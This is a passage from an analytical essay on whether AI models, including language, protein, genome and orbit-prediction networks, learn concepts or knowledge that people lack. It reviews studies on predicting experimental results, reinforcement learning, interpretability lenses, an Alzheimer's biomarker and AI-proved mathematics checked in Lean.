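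The governor's name would be AI-only knowledge of the first grade, a new combination of human concepts. There could be a great deal of such knowledge, because the number of pairs of facts grows with the square of the number of facts, and no person has read enough to check more than a tiny share of the pairs in the scientific literature. The cultural-technology view allows for roughly this, since on that view models could find connections between fields that nobody has noticed.

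### Predicting the results of experiments

If pretraining combines scattered knowledge, a model should be able to predict results that specialists cannot. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, each paired with an altered version that had the same background and methods but a different, plausible result. The task was to pick the real abstract.

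The researchers measured how high a probability each model gave to the words in each version and counted the version with the more probable wording as its choice, without asking the model any questions. The models averaged 81.4%, against 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff. Guessing would score 50%. When the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on that abstract, the human score rose to 66.2%.

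The models might have done well by memorising papers in their training data. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the abstracts were unusually familiar to the models, unlike the Gettysburg Address, which is widely copied. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the early papers were more likely to have circulated before publication. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences containing the results, so they must have also used the background and methods.

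The models and the experts found different abstracts difficult. The average correlation in difficulty between a model and the experts was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between two models. Part of this gap may be noise in the human figures, because the reliability of an estimate of how hard people find an abstract depends on how many of them tried it. Still, like the vision models, the language models agreed much more with each other than with people.

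*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result on the same test. Versions of GPT-2 trained on neuroscience text matched or exceeded the experts. On average, how difficult the questions were for one model correlated 0.74 with how difficult they were for another, but only 0.11 with how difficult they were for people. Some of the models had learned to read text backwards, unlike human experts, and did about as well as the others. The replication is useful but limited because it used the same abstracts and human scores as the earlier study.

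Luo and colleagues compared the models with individual experts, so their result doesn't show that the models know regularities in neuroscience that no expert does. If eleven neuroscientists were each right 63.4% of the time and made independent errors, the earlier formula implies that their majority vote would be right about 82% of the time, slightly more often than the models. Real experts share some errors, so a real vote would do worse, but the models' advantage could still come largely from averaging over the literature. Their low correlation with people doesn't rule this out, because the average of the literature might differ from the opinions of those 171 people.

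Other comparisons partly support this reading. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared forecasts for a large behavioural experiment on emotions and gender. The combined forecasts of 119 experts correlated at 0.87 with the actual effects, and GPT-4's correlated at 0.89. So GPT-4 did about as well as the experts combined, but not noticeably better.

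A specially trained model has beaten a small group of experts at predicting which of two AI research ideas would work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it search the literature. The model was right on 29 of 45 pairs of ideas about language processing (64.4%), while the majority vote of five specialists was right on 22 (48.9%), no better than guessing. When the researchers picked the best specialist for each topic after the fact, the human score was 27 (60%).

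This comparison alone would prove little because it used so few pairs, but the same system scored 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects that no model could have read about. Standard models scored close to 50% on the full test, even with the same search tool. The test counted an answer as wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places, so the scores may slightly understate the standard models' knowledge. Most of the useful information must have come from the 6,000 training outcomes. Human researchers also learn from outcomes, but few will have studied nearly that many.

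*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some were multiple choice, and others required a number or an explanation. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts scored about 20%. These models had hardly any advantage over people, even though they were much more capable than the ones that easily beat people in neuroscience. Newer models may do better.

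The two studies also differ on whether models are more accurate when they are more confident. Luo and colleagues found that they were in neuroscience, but Sehwag and colleagues found that models scored about 20% however predictable they judged the outcome to be. Experts' accuracy in the same study rose from about 5% on outcomes they thought unpredictable to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The two results may differ because Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to state it. A model might hold useful information in its probabilities without being able to report it. In line with this, Luo and colleagues found that versions trained for conversation predicted results worse than versions that had only been pretrained.

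### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Averaging and recombination both draw on knowledge already in the text. Silver and Sutton's era of experience depends on a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, adding more. AlphaZero showed that reinforcement learning can produce knowledge. But a language model already has strong tendencies when reinforcement learning begins, and researchers disagree about whether it learns anything new from rewards or only comes to do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

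The usual test is called pass-at-k. A model makes k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one of them is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A score at k = 1 measures how reliably the model solves a problem, while a score at a large k measures whether it can solve the problem at all. The invented figures below show scores on two problems for a pretrained "base" model and for the same model after reinforcement learning.

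| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt, problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate per attempt, problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does about four times as well as the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, but the trained model never solves problem B. This can happen if the method that works on A doesn't work on B, because training may make the model stop using the rarer method that B needs.

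Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image problems, using several model families and training algorithms. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models did better with many. They also measured how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. In their view, the trained models' abilities come from the base model and cannot go beyond it.

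If Yue and colleagues are right, this kind of reinforcement learning makes good answers more common without creating new ones, rather like lowering the sampling temperature. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, can add new ways of reasoning. But distillation only passes on what the stronger model already knows, so it doesn't explain where that knowledge came from.

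Researchers at Nvidia replied in 2025 that earlier training runs had been too short. They reported that a small model, trained for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, solved problems that its base model failed however many attempts they allowed it. The dispute continued in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claimed that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model's abilities when it uses a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, usually starting with easier ones.

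The length and order of training might matter. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will find the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will find the proof about 35% of the time. But if training starts with ten-step proofs and rewards only complete ones, the model will almost never receive a reward and will learn almost nothing. It has to practise first on proofs of one or two steps, where it sometimes succeeds, and then move on to longer ones.

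In that example, training has only made existing steps more reliable, but the model can now do something nobody would have seen the base model do. So the two sides may be describing the same change. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the base model could in principle write any proof. An untrained AlphaZero network could likewise play a perfect game by luck, but nobody would say it already knew how to play chess.

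The finding of Yue and colleagues is therefore best read as a claim about practical numbers of attempts, and it doesn't establish a permanent limit. The result is still serious because it suggests that much of the early success of reasoning models came from greater reliability, and that training can make some problems harder to solve. Developers of the strongest commercial models rarely release the base versions, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them. The mathematical discoveries of 2025 and 2026 are further evidence of what trained models can do, but a discovery alone doesn't show which stage of training made it possible.

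### How much of a model can be put into words

People can more easily learn what a model knows if the model can express it, whatever stage of training the knowledge came from. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method, the Jacobian lens, for finding the parts of a representation that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how a small change in a representation would affect the words the model might go on to produce.

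Let h be the representation at one layer, and h′ the representation at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The researchers calculated how much each number in h′ would change if each number in h changed slightly, and averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h′ / ∂h

They could then score every word in the model's vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

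W is the part of the model that turns its last representation into a score for each word, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging matters because a representation might lead to a word in one particular sentence for accidental reasons. The lens picks out words that it would tend to produce across many contexts. (Strictly, these are word-pieces, and a long word may consist of several.)

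The lens often shows steps in the model's reasoning that never appear in its answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The same kind of swap worked on 70% of 50 similar questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 to calculate, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers.

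This expressible part is small, with about 25 words meaningfully active at a time. Together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's representations, after allowing for what random directions would explain. For several reasons, this doesn't mean that 90% of what goes on in a language model is beyond words.

Even familiar human concepts lie mostly outside the expressible part. When the researchers asked a model about ordinary concepts and recorded its representations, the part that the lens can read typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in a concept's representation. But that small part had most of the influence on what the model said. When researchers swapped it between two concepts, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

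Much of the remainder also seems routine. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with features from sparse autoencoders and found that the features outside the expressible part were mostly about grammar and other bookkeeping. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares such processing with the brain activity that adjusts our posture while we read. People have words for posture, but they can't report most of what their brains do to maintain it.

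Information can also move into the expressible part when a task requires it. Claude can continue a passage whose lines all break at about the same width, which requires keeping track of the width, but the lens shows no numbers while it writes. If someone asks how long the lines are, numbers appear in the lens and the model answers, for example, "46".

A model could still have concepts that people lack. The lens can show only concepts that have a name in the model's vocabulary, which comes from text that people wrote. A concept without a name might appear as a scatter of loosely related words, or might not appear at all. The researchers report that they can't make sense of some readouts and don't know whether these are noise, concepts with longer names, or something real that they fail to recognise. The lens also shows little of use in roughly the first third of the layers. It therefore provides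 good evidence that some of a model's reasoning uses human concepts, but it can't measure how much the model knows that people don't.

The part the model can express was present before the later stages of training. Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with its finished version and found that later training mainly gave the model the assistant's point of view. For example, concern for a user's safety appears while the finished model is still reading the user's message. This changes what the model attends to and doesn't require new concepts.

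### When written reasoning becomes hard to read

The steps that reasoning models write out before they answer help them reach the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the most active words in the expressible part of Claude's representations and gave it school mathematics problems. Its performance suffered much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. Presumably the model could write down what it would otherwise have had to keep in its representations. If reinforcement learning were pushing models towards concepts that people lack, one might therefore expect to see signs of this in their written reasoning.

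There is some sign that reinforcement learning can move a model's reasoning away from ordinary human writing. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, often mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to follow. In a later model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's scores.

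That small loss suggests the mixed text was of some use. But mixing languages is weak evidence of alien concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that when Claude answers a question in Chinese about the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appears in its middle layers. A model can evidently use one concept with words from several languages, so it may switch to whichever word comes most easily. Bilingual people do the same, and someone who spoke both languages could follow the mixed text.

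Strange text might also be shorthand. A mathematician's private notes use ordinary mathematical concepts but are unreadable to most people, and a reward that favours short solutions would encourage a model to write in the same way. Or the text might be noise. A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't discourage meaningless phrases that do no harm, and a model may learn to repeat one that happened to appear in successful attempts. The same kind of accident can make separately trained systems diverge.

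Researchers could test these explanations by editing the reasoning partway through and letting the model continue. If the odd passages are noise, deleting them should not affect the answers. If they are shorthand, deleting them should make the answers less accurate, but replacing them with a full explanation in plain language should not. If they express a new concept, the model would lose accuracy even when they are replaced with a plain explanation of ordinary length, and might recover only if the explanation were very long or included the new term.

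Even that result would need careful interpretation, because a model trained on its own style may do worse with any unfamiliar wording. A control could replace readable passages with equally unfamiliar paraphrases to measure how much accuracy the model loses from the change of style alone. Readable reasoning doesn't prove that a model uses human concepts either, because the model can use an ordinary word in a slightly different sense, as Hewitt and colleagues expect with "sentiment", and a reader would have no reason to notice. For now, language mixing and shorthand seem likelier explanations than new concepts, because models already do both. Poor readability alone should therefore count as only weak evidence that language models have moved beyond human concepts.

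## Models trained on planets, proteins and genomes

Measurements such as planetary positions and DNA sequences contain no words like "force" or "gene", so a model trained only on them can't pick up human concepts from text. If it develops the concepts of physics or biology anyway, it must have learned them from the data, as AlphaZero learned the value of a queen from games against itself.

### Orbits without gravity

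In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of each sun and its planets, weekly in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols, and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next symbols. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position in solar systems that were not in its training data.

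To find out what the network had learned, the researchers gave it a few examples from each of 100 small new tasks and looked at how it filled in the rest. The answers depended in a simple way on the system's state, which in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. A physicist might guess this from the examples and would then give similar answers for planets in similar states. The network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar ones.

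They also tested it on gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at a distance r:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

After further training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the others poorly. The researchers then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for a formula to summarise a set of numbers. The program produced a different formula for each of five samples of the network's predictions, and none resembled Newton's law. One of them was

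F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

which leaves out distance altogether. When a comparison system received the true state, the same program recovered Newton's law from its predictions every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules of thumb and no single law.

### Predicting well without the concept

The training task never required the network to work out a force. The researchers had left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was a simple closed curve, and a network can continue such a curve from a long enough stretch of it.

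Vafa and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the board game Othello, where players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Networks they trained on the moves of millions of games usually predicted legal next moves. But when the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some of the discs wrong. The incorrect board often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the network had recovered just enough of the board to work out the legal moves.

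The main objection to the orbit experiment is that the researchers' choices made Newton's law needlessly hard to find. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin started out as a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, and it learned this kind of relationship only partly. A linear probe could recover the coordinates with an r² of about 0.86, but a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points, which is too inaccurate for calculating a force that depends on distance.

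In small experiments with a simple oscillation, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the network's map of space roughly followed

1 − r² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Halving the number of bins therefore reduced the error by a factor of about 2.5, while doubling the data reduced it by a factor of about 2.2. In larger experiments, extra data helped less and less, and using fewer bins was still the most effective remedy.

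They then replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, added noise to the training data so that the network learned to handle its own small errors, and limited how much of the past it could use. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when it could use a long stretch of the past, but developed representations of force when it could use only a very short one.

Newton's law of motion explains why the length of the view matters. For a short time step Δt, it says approximately that

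r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³

Here r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun at time t, and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms keep the planet moving in a straight line at a steady speed, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse in the usual way, so a network given only the last two needs something like the last term, while a network given a whole orbit doesn't.

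This is good evidence that the same kind of network can arrive at either of two human concepts, depending on a constraint its designers choose, but weaker evidence that networks will find Newton's law unprompted. Liu and colleagues reasonably say their changes assume little about gravity, but they knew which law they were looking for, and the short view suits that law. In the simulated orbits they describe, every sun also had the same strength, whereas the suns in the original experiment varied in strength.

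The force test may also have been unfair for another reason. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its mass, just as heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. The network was given only positions, so it may have had almost no way to work out a planet's mass, while the comparison system was given the mass directly. The missing mass can't easily explain the whole failure, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could get from the positions.

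The kind of network also matters. In another test by Vafa and colleagues, networks read lists of steps left and right along a line with five positions. The researchers scored how consistently each network gave the same answer for two lists that ended at the same position, with 1 being perfect. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory at each step, scored 0.78. A transformer, the design used in the orbit experiment and in most language models, scored 0.48.

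The strange formulas summarise inconsistent and inaccurate predictions, and the search program will return a formula whether or not there is a law to find, so the formulas are not an alien theory of gravity. The network can predict orbits well, but so can astronomers. This case therefore shows no AI-only knowledge, not even of the first grade, which is new combinations of human concepts.

### What protein models learn from sequences

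A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. A protein language model is trained only on the sequences of amino acids, without information about the proteins' shapes or functions. It typically learns by predicting amino acids that the training program has hidden.

Such models still learn a good deal of biology. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, examines attention weights, which control how much one position in a sequence influences the model's processing of another. Up to 63% of the strong weights connect amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. Up to 51% point to sites where the protein binds other molecules, compared with 4.8% by chance. Amino acids that touch often have to change together as a protein evolves, so knowing one helps to predict the other. The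 review warns that the correlation between attention and structure does not prove that a model relies on structure when it makes predictions.

According to the same review, one analysis also used sparse autoencoders to split the representations of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, into 2,309 features. Researchers usually identify features by comparing them with databases of known biology, but these databases are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a leading collection of motifs, which are short sequence patterns with a known function, contained only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs by experiment is slow. A feature that matches no entry may be a real motif nobody has catalogued, something biologists have recorded elsewhere, or an artifact of the autoencoder. The number of unmatched features is therefore a poor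 estimate of how much the model has learned that biologists don't know.

*PLM-eXplain* divides a protein model's representations into one part for a list of properties that biologists have defined and another for whatever the list leaves out. This helps explain predictions, but biologists know far more than any such list contains, so the second part is not knowledge that only the AI has.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* comes closer to finding something new. It describes a protein model trained further to predict the temperature at which nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, lose their shape. Some of the trained model's features corresponded to known causes of stability, such as the chemical bridges called disulfide bonds. Others corresponded to amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability.

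These are unconfirmed candidates. To test one, researchers could replace the amino acid and measure whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature. Even a confirmed candidate would belong to the first grade, because "amino acid" and "stability" are both familiar concepts. The method also favours findings of this kind, because experts still interpret the features largely by hand and are more likely to notice those that resemble something they know. The study suggests that viewing tools such as InterPLM could speed up this work.

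An unmatched feature can also reveal a gap in a database. Suppose a feature is active at a certain type of binding site in every protein known to have one, and also in a protein with no such site on record. If an experiment then finds the site, the model had information about that protein that people lacked. This would be a new fact about a familiar kind of object, and even many such facts would not add a new concept to biology.

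### Features of the genome

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of DNA, from all the main branches of life. Researchers found features inside the model that correspond to several things biologists had already named. Some mark the boundaries between exons, the parts of a gene kept in its final message, and introns, which the cell cuts out. Others mark places where proteins attach to DNA to control genes, elements of protein structure, and prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. ScienceBlog also describes a feature that responds to spacers, which are typically pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections.

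A more systematic test compared Evo 2's features with human genomic annotations, which are records of what each stretch of the genome does. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the autoencoder's features were more interpretable than the model's raw representations in 42 of 55 evaluations (76%), and that the middle layers worked best. This result compares two ways of reading the model, so it doesn't mean that 76% of Evo 2's features match known biology.

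The *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, an online tool from Arc Institute, the research institute behind Evo 2, displays only features that correspond to known genomic concepts and ranks them by how accurately they identify those concepts. This selection makes the model's features appear to match known biology more completely than they do. Goodfire, the interpretability company that trained the autoencoder, hopes the method will also extract "previously hidden biological knowledge".

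For now, the unmatched features could be any mixture of knowledge and noise. The matches also call for some caution, because autoencoders can find interpretable features even in untrained networks, and exons differ from introns in simple letter statistics. Looking for the same matches in an untrained genome model would be a useful control. *Hidden State Genomics*, a study of a different genome model, notes that benchmark results have raised doubts about what such models encode. Still, a match with an exon boundary is better evidence than a plausible label from a language model, because biologists established the boundaries independently of the network.

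Evo 2's predictions may contain more AI-only knowledge than its labelled features do. The model can predict whether a change in DNA is harmful without being trained for that task. This includes changes in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and some changes outside genes. If it correctly predicts the effect of a change that nobody has studied, a laboratory can confirm the prediction without anyone knowing how the model made it. That would be third-grade knowledge, which people can check but not grasp, at least until someone traces the reason for the prediction. The reason might turn out to be a known mechanism acting somewhere biologists hadn't seen it before.

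### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that builds biological AI models, announced that they had extracted a new kind of marker for Alzheimer's disease from a neural network. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the method.

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente trained its model, Pleiades, on human DNA, including such fragments, and on methylation, small chemical tags on DNA that help control genes. *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* reports that larger versions of Pleiades were better at identifying known elements of the genome. Prima Mente then trained a classifier on Pleiades's representations to detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with it.

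Researchers expected methylation to be the main signal. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades's last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with DNA fragment length.

Fragment length reflects how DNA is wrapped around protein spools in the cell, because the wrapping protects it when enzymes cut it up. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs wrap around the spool and another 20 or so are held next to it, which is why fragments in blood are most often about 167 base pairs long. Pleiades arranged fragments by length along a U-shaped curve, and Goodfire reports that the curve's shape changes at 147 and 167 base pairs. However, Goodfire calls 167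 a point of minimum curvature in one passage of its report and a peak in another, so it's unclear how much to read into the shape.

The researchers then built a simple statistical model that does not use Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, and of these 2,478 measures they kept the 11 that most consistently separated patients from healthy people. They tested this model on 25 people from a different study and compared it with models built from other measurements.

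| Measurements used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5. If 12 of the 25 people had the disease, there would be 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and a score of 0.78 would mean the model gave the patient the higher score in about 122 of them.

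With so few people, the results are very uncertain. The interval for fragment length starts just above chance and overlaps heavily with the intervals for methylation and cell type, so the test does not show that fragment length works better. Goodfire acknowledges the small sample and says validation in larger groups is under way.

The signal might also come from how the samples were handled. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review, reports that collection tubes, preservatives, centrifuges and the enzymes used to prepare DNA can significantly distort fragment patterns. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking regions within each person instead of using absolute lengths. They also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51, no better than guessing. This makes it less likely that the classifier detects brain disease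 in general, but doesn't rule out a flaw specific to the Alzheimer's samples.

The marker was also less new than the announcement suggests. Fragment length was already one of the most studied properties of DNA in cancer patients' blood. Cui, Du and colleagues had also measured it in 48 stroke patients and 20 healthy people in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (2020). According to a 2025 review, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research*, researchers had already found notable differences in fragmentation between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people and suggested using them for diagnosis. Goodfire's narrower claim, that nobody had systematically applied the method to Alzheimer's disease, may still be right.

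Two studies by other groups make a link between DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease more plausible, but neither tested Goodfire's 11 measures, so they don't confirm this particular marker. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* reports that fragment analysis detected Alzheimer's disease in a group of 645 ageing people. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026) describes a study of 1,576 people that extended the method from cancer to liver disease and found possible signs of other chronic illness.

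If the marker holds up, it will belong to the first grade, since it links a known measurement to a known disease. Researchers used Pleiades to choose which of many known measurements to try. This is still valuable, and it is an example of people learning from a network trained on nature. But the simple model keeps only what the researchers could express as fragment lengths, so it leaves out anything stranger that Pleiades uses to recognise the disease.

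### Why some concepts reappear and others don't

Part of the difference between the orbit network and the biological models comes from how researchers tested them. For proteins and genomes, researchers counted a concept as present if some feature tracked it. Vafa and colleagues used a stricter test, which required their network to apply the concept to new tasks. The orbit network has at least a rough concept of position by the easier standard, since a probe could read the coordinates. Evo 2 might fail the stricter test for some of the concepts that its features seem to match.

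Some concepts are also much closer to the input than others. Pleiades could get a fragment's length by counting letters, so finding length in its last layer is no more impressive than finding the number of pieces deep inside AlphaZero. But the Alzheimer's classifier relied surprisingly heavily on length. Force is much further from the input, because a list of positions doesn't include it and a network has to calculate it.

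What a model learns probably depends most on what its training task rewards. The letters of DNA follow different patterns on either side of an exon boundary, so a model that recognises the boundary will predict them better. The patterns differ because the cell treats exons and introns differently. The orbit network could simply extend the curve, so it gained little from calculating a force. More varied data might have changed this. If the planets had pulled strongly on one another, their paths would not have been neat ellipses, and a law of force would have been much more useful.

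This pattern fits Kulveit's view that convergence depends on learners facing similar pressures. It also complicates the idea that more capable systems will have concepts closer to human ones. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the network that saw more of the past learned Kepler's ellipses, and the one that saw less learned Newton's forces. People need compact laws because they have little memory, but a large network can store many special cases. Unless its training includes problems where those special cases fail, training may not push it to learn the law behind them.

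## New mathematics and science from general AI models

General models such as GPT and Claude are trained on much of what people have written about every science, so the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others asked why these models had discovered so little. A person who had memorised the medical literature would presumably sometimes notice that a drug for one disease should also help with another. The apparent lack of such discoveries seemed to support the limitation view that models mostly reorganise human text.

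In an early attempt to answer the sceptics, OpenAI's Kevin Weil wrongly claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, had listed them as open only because he didn't know of those papers.

A much stronger result came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős. In 1946, he had asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum number grows barely faster than n, so that for any ε above zero it eventually stays below n^(1+ε). The disproof shows that for some fixed ε above zero, arbitrarily large sets of points exceed this limit. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes one mathematician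 who credited the model with "original ingenious ideas", and another, Jacob Tsimerman, who had tried to disprove the conjecture himself and failed. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the disproof has already led to further work by others.

So the premise of Patel's question no longer holds in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the unit-distance result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, though only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

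### Sixty-eight open problems

Companies announce their successes and seldom list the problems their models failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore fixed a set of 68 conjectures in advance. Bloom chose the problems that seemed most difficult and interesting from 652 open problems on his website. One asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the set includes a separate conjecture for each.

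Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tests models on 68 conjectures. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. It must produce a complete proof or disproof that software can check. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 (3%). Epoch also made less systematic attempts, some with larger budgets, which reportedly brought the number solved to five.

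The models Epoch tested were trained on text written no later than June 2026, before anyone had published a solution to any of these problems. Bloom could have overlooked an old solution again, but that is less likely with problems this prominent.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The 3% therefore understates what AI could do that autumn with a stronger model and more money. OpenAI's largest effort, on a problem about fluids, produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, this would cost $1.3 million, more than 4,000 times Epoch's budget for one problem. As in the dispute over reinforcement learning, whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how much it is allowed to try.

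People posed all 68 problems, so the answers are new facts about familiar concepts. Any new concept an AI used would have to be in the proof.

### How software checks a proof

Epoch and OpenAI check proofs with Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI can write out a mathematical argument in full. Take the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice some whole number, so call the two numbers 2k and 2m. Then

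2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

and the sum is twice k + m. A Lean proof has to supply the number k + m and justify the equation by a rule. That rule needs its own proof, and so on back to a few basic assumptions, called axioms. A small program called the kernel checks every step. If the author had written k − m by mistake, the kernel would reject the proof.

The kernel checks every proof by the same rules, whoever wrote it, so nobody has to trust the AI. A model can try thousands of flawed arguments, but only a proof that passes this check counts.

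The kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so a proof can be certain before anyone understands it. To understand it, a mathematician would also want to know why the argument takes the route it does, which few steps matter most, why earlier attempts failed, and whether the method would work elsewhere. People used to check a proof by following its reasoning, so they normally gained some of this understanding as they checked. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

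Lean checks only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to check that this statement matches the real problem. This is usually far easier than following the proof, but a mistake would be serious. For example, if someone formalized a conjecture about all even numbers above 2 but left out "above 2", Lean might accept a disproof that used 2 as the counterexample, even though the real conjecture excludes 2.

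### A fluid that speeds up without limit

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the proof by far the most important an AI has found, if it survives further scrutiny.

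For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

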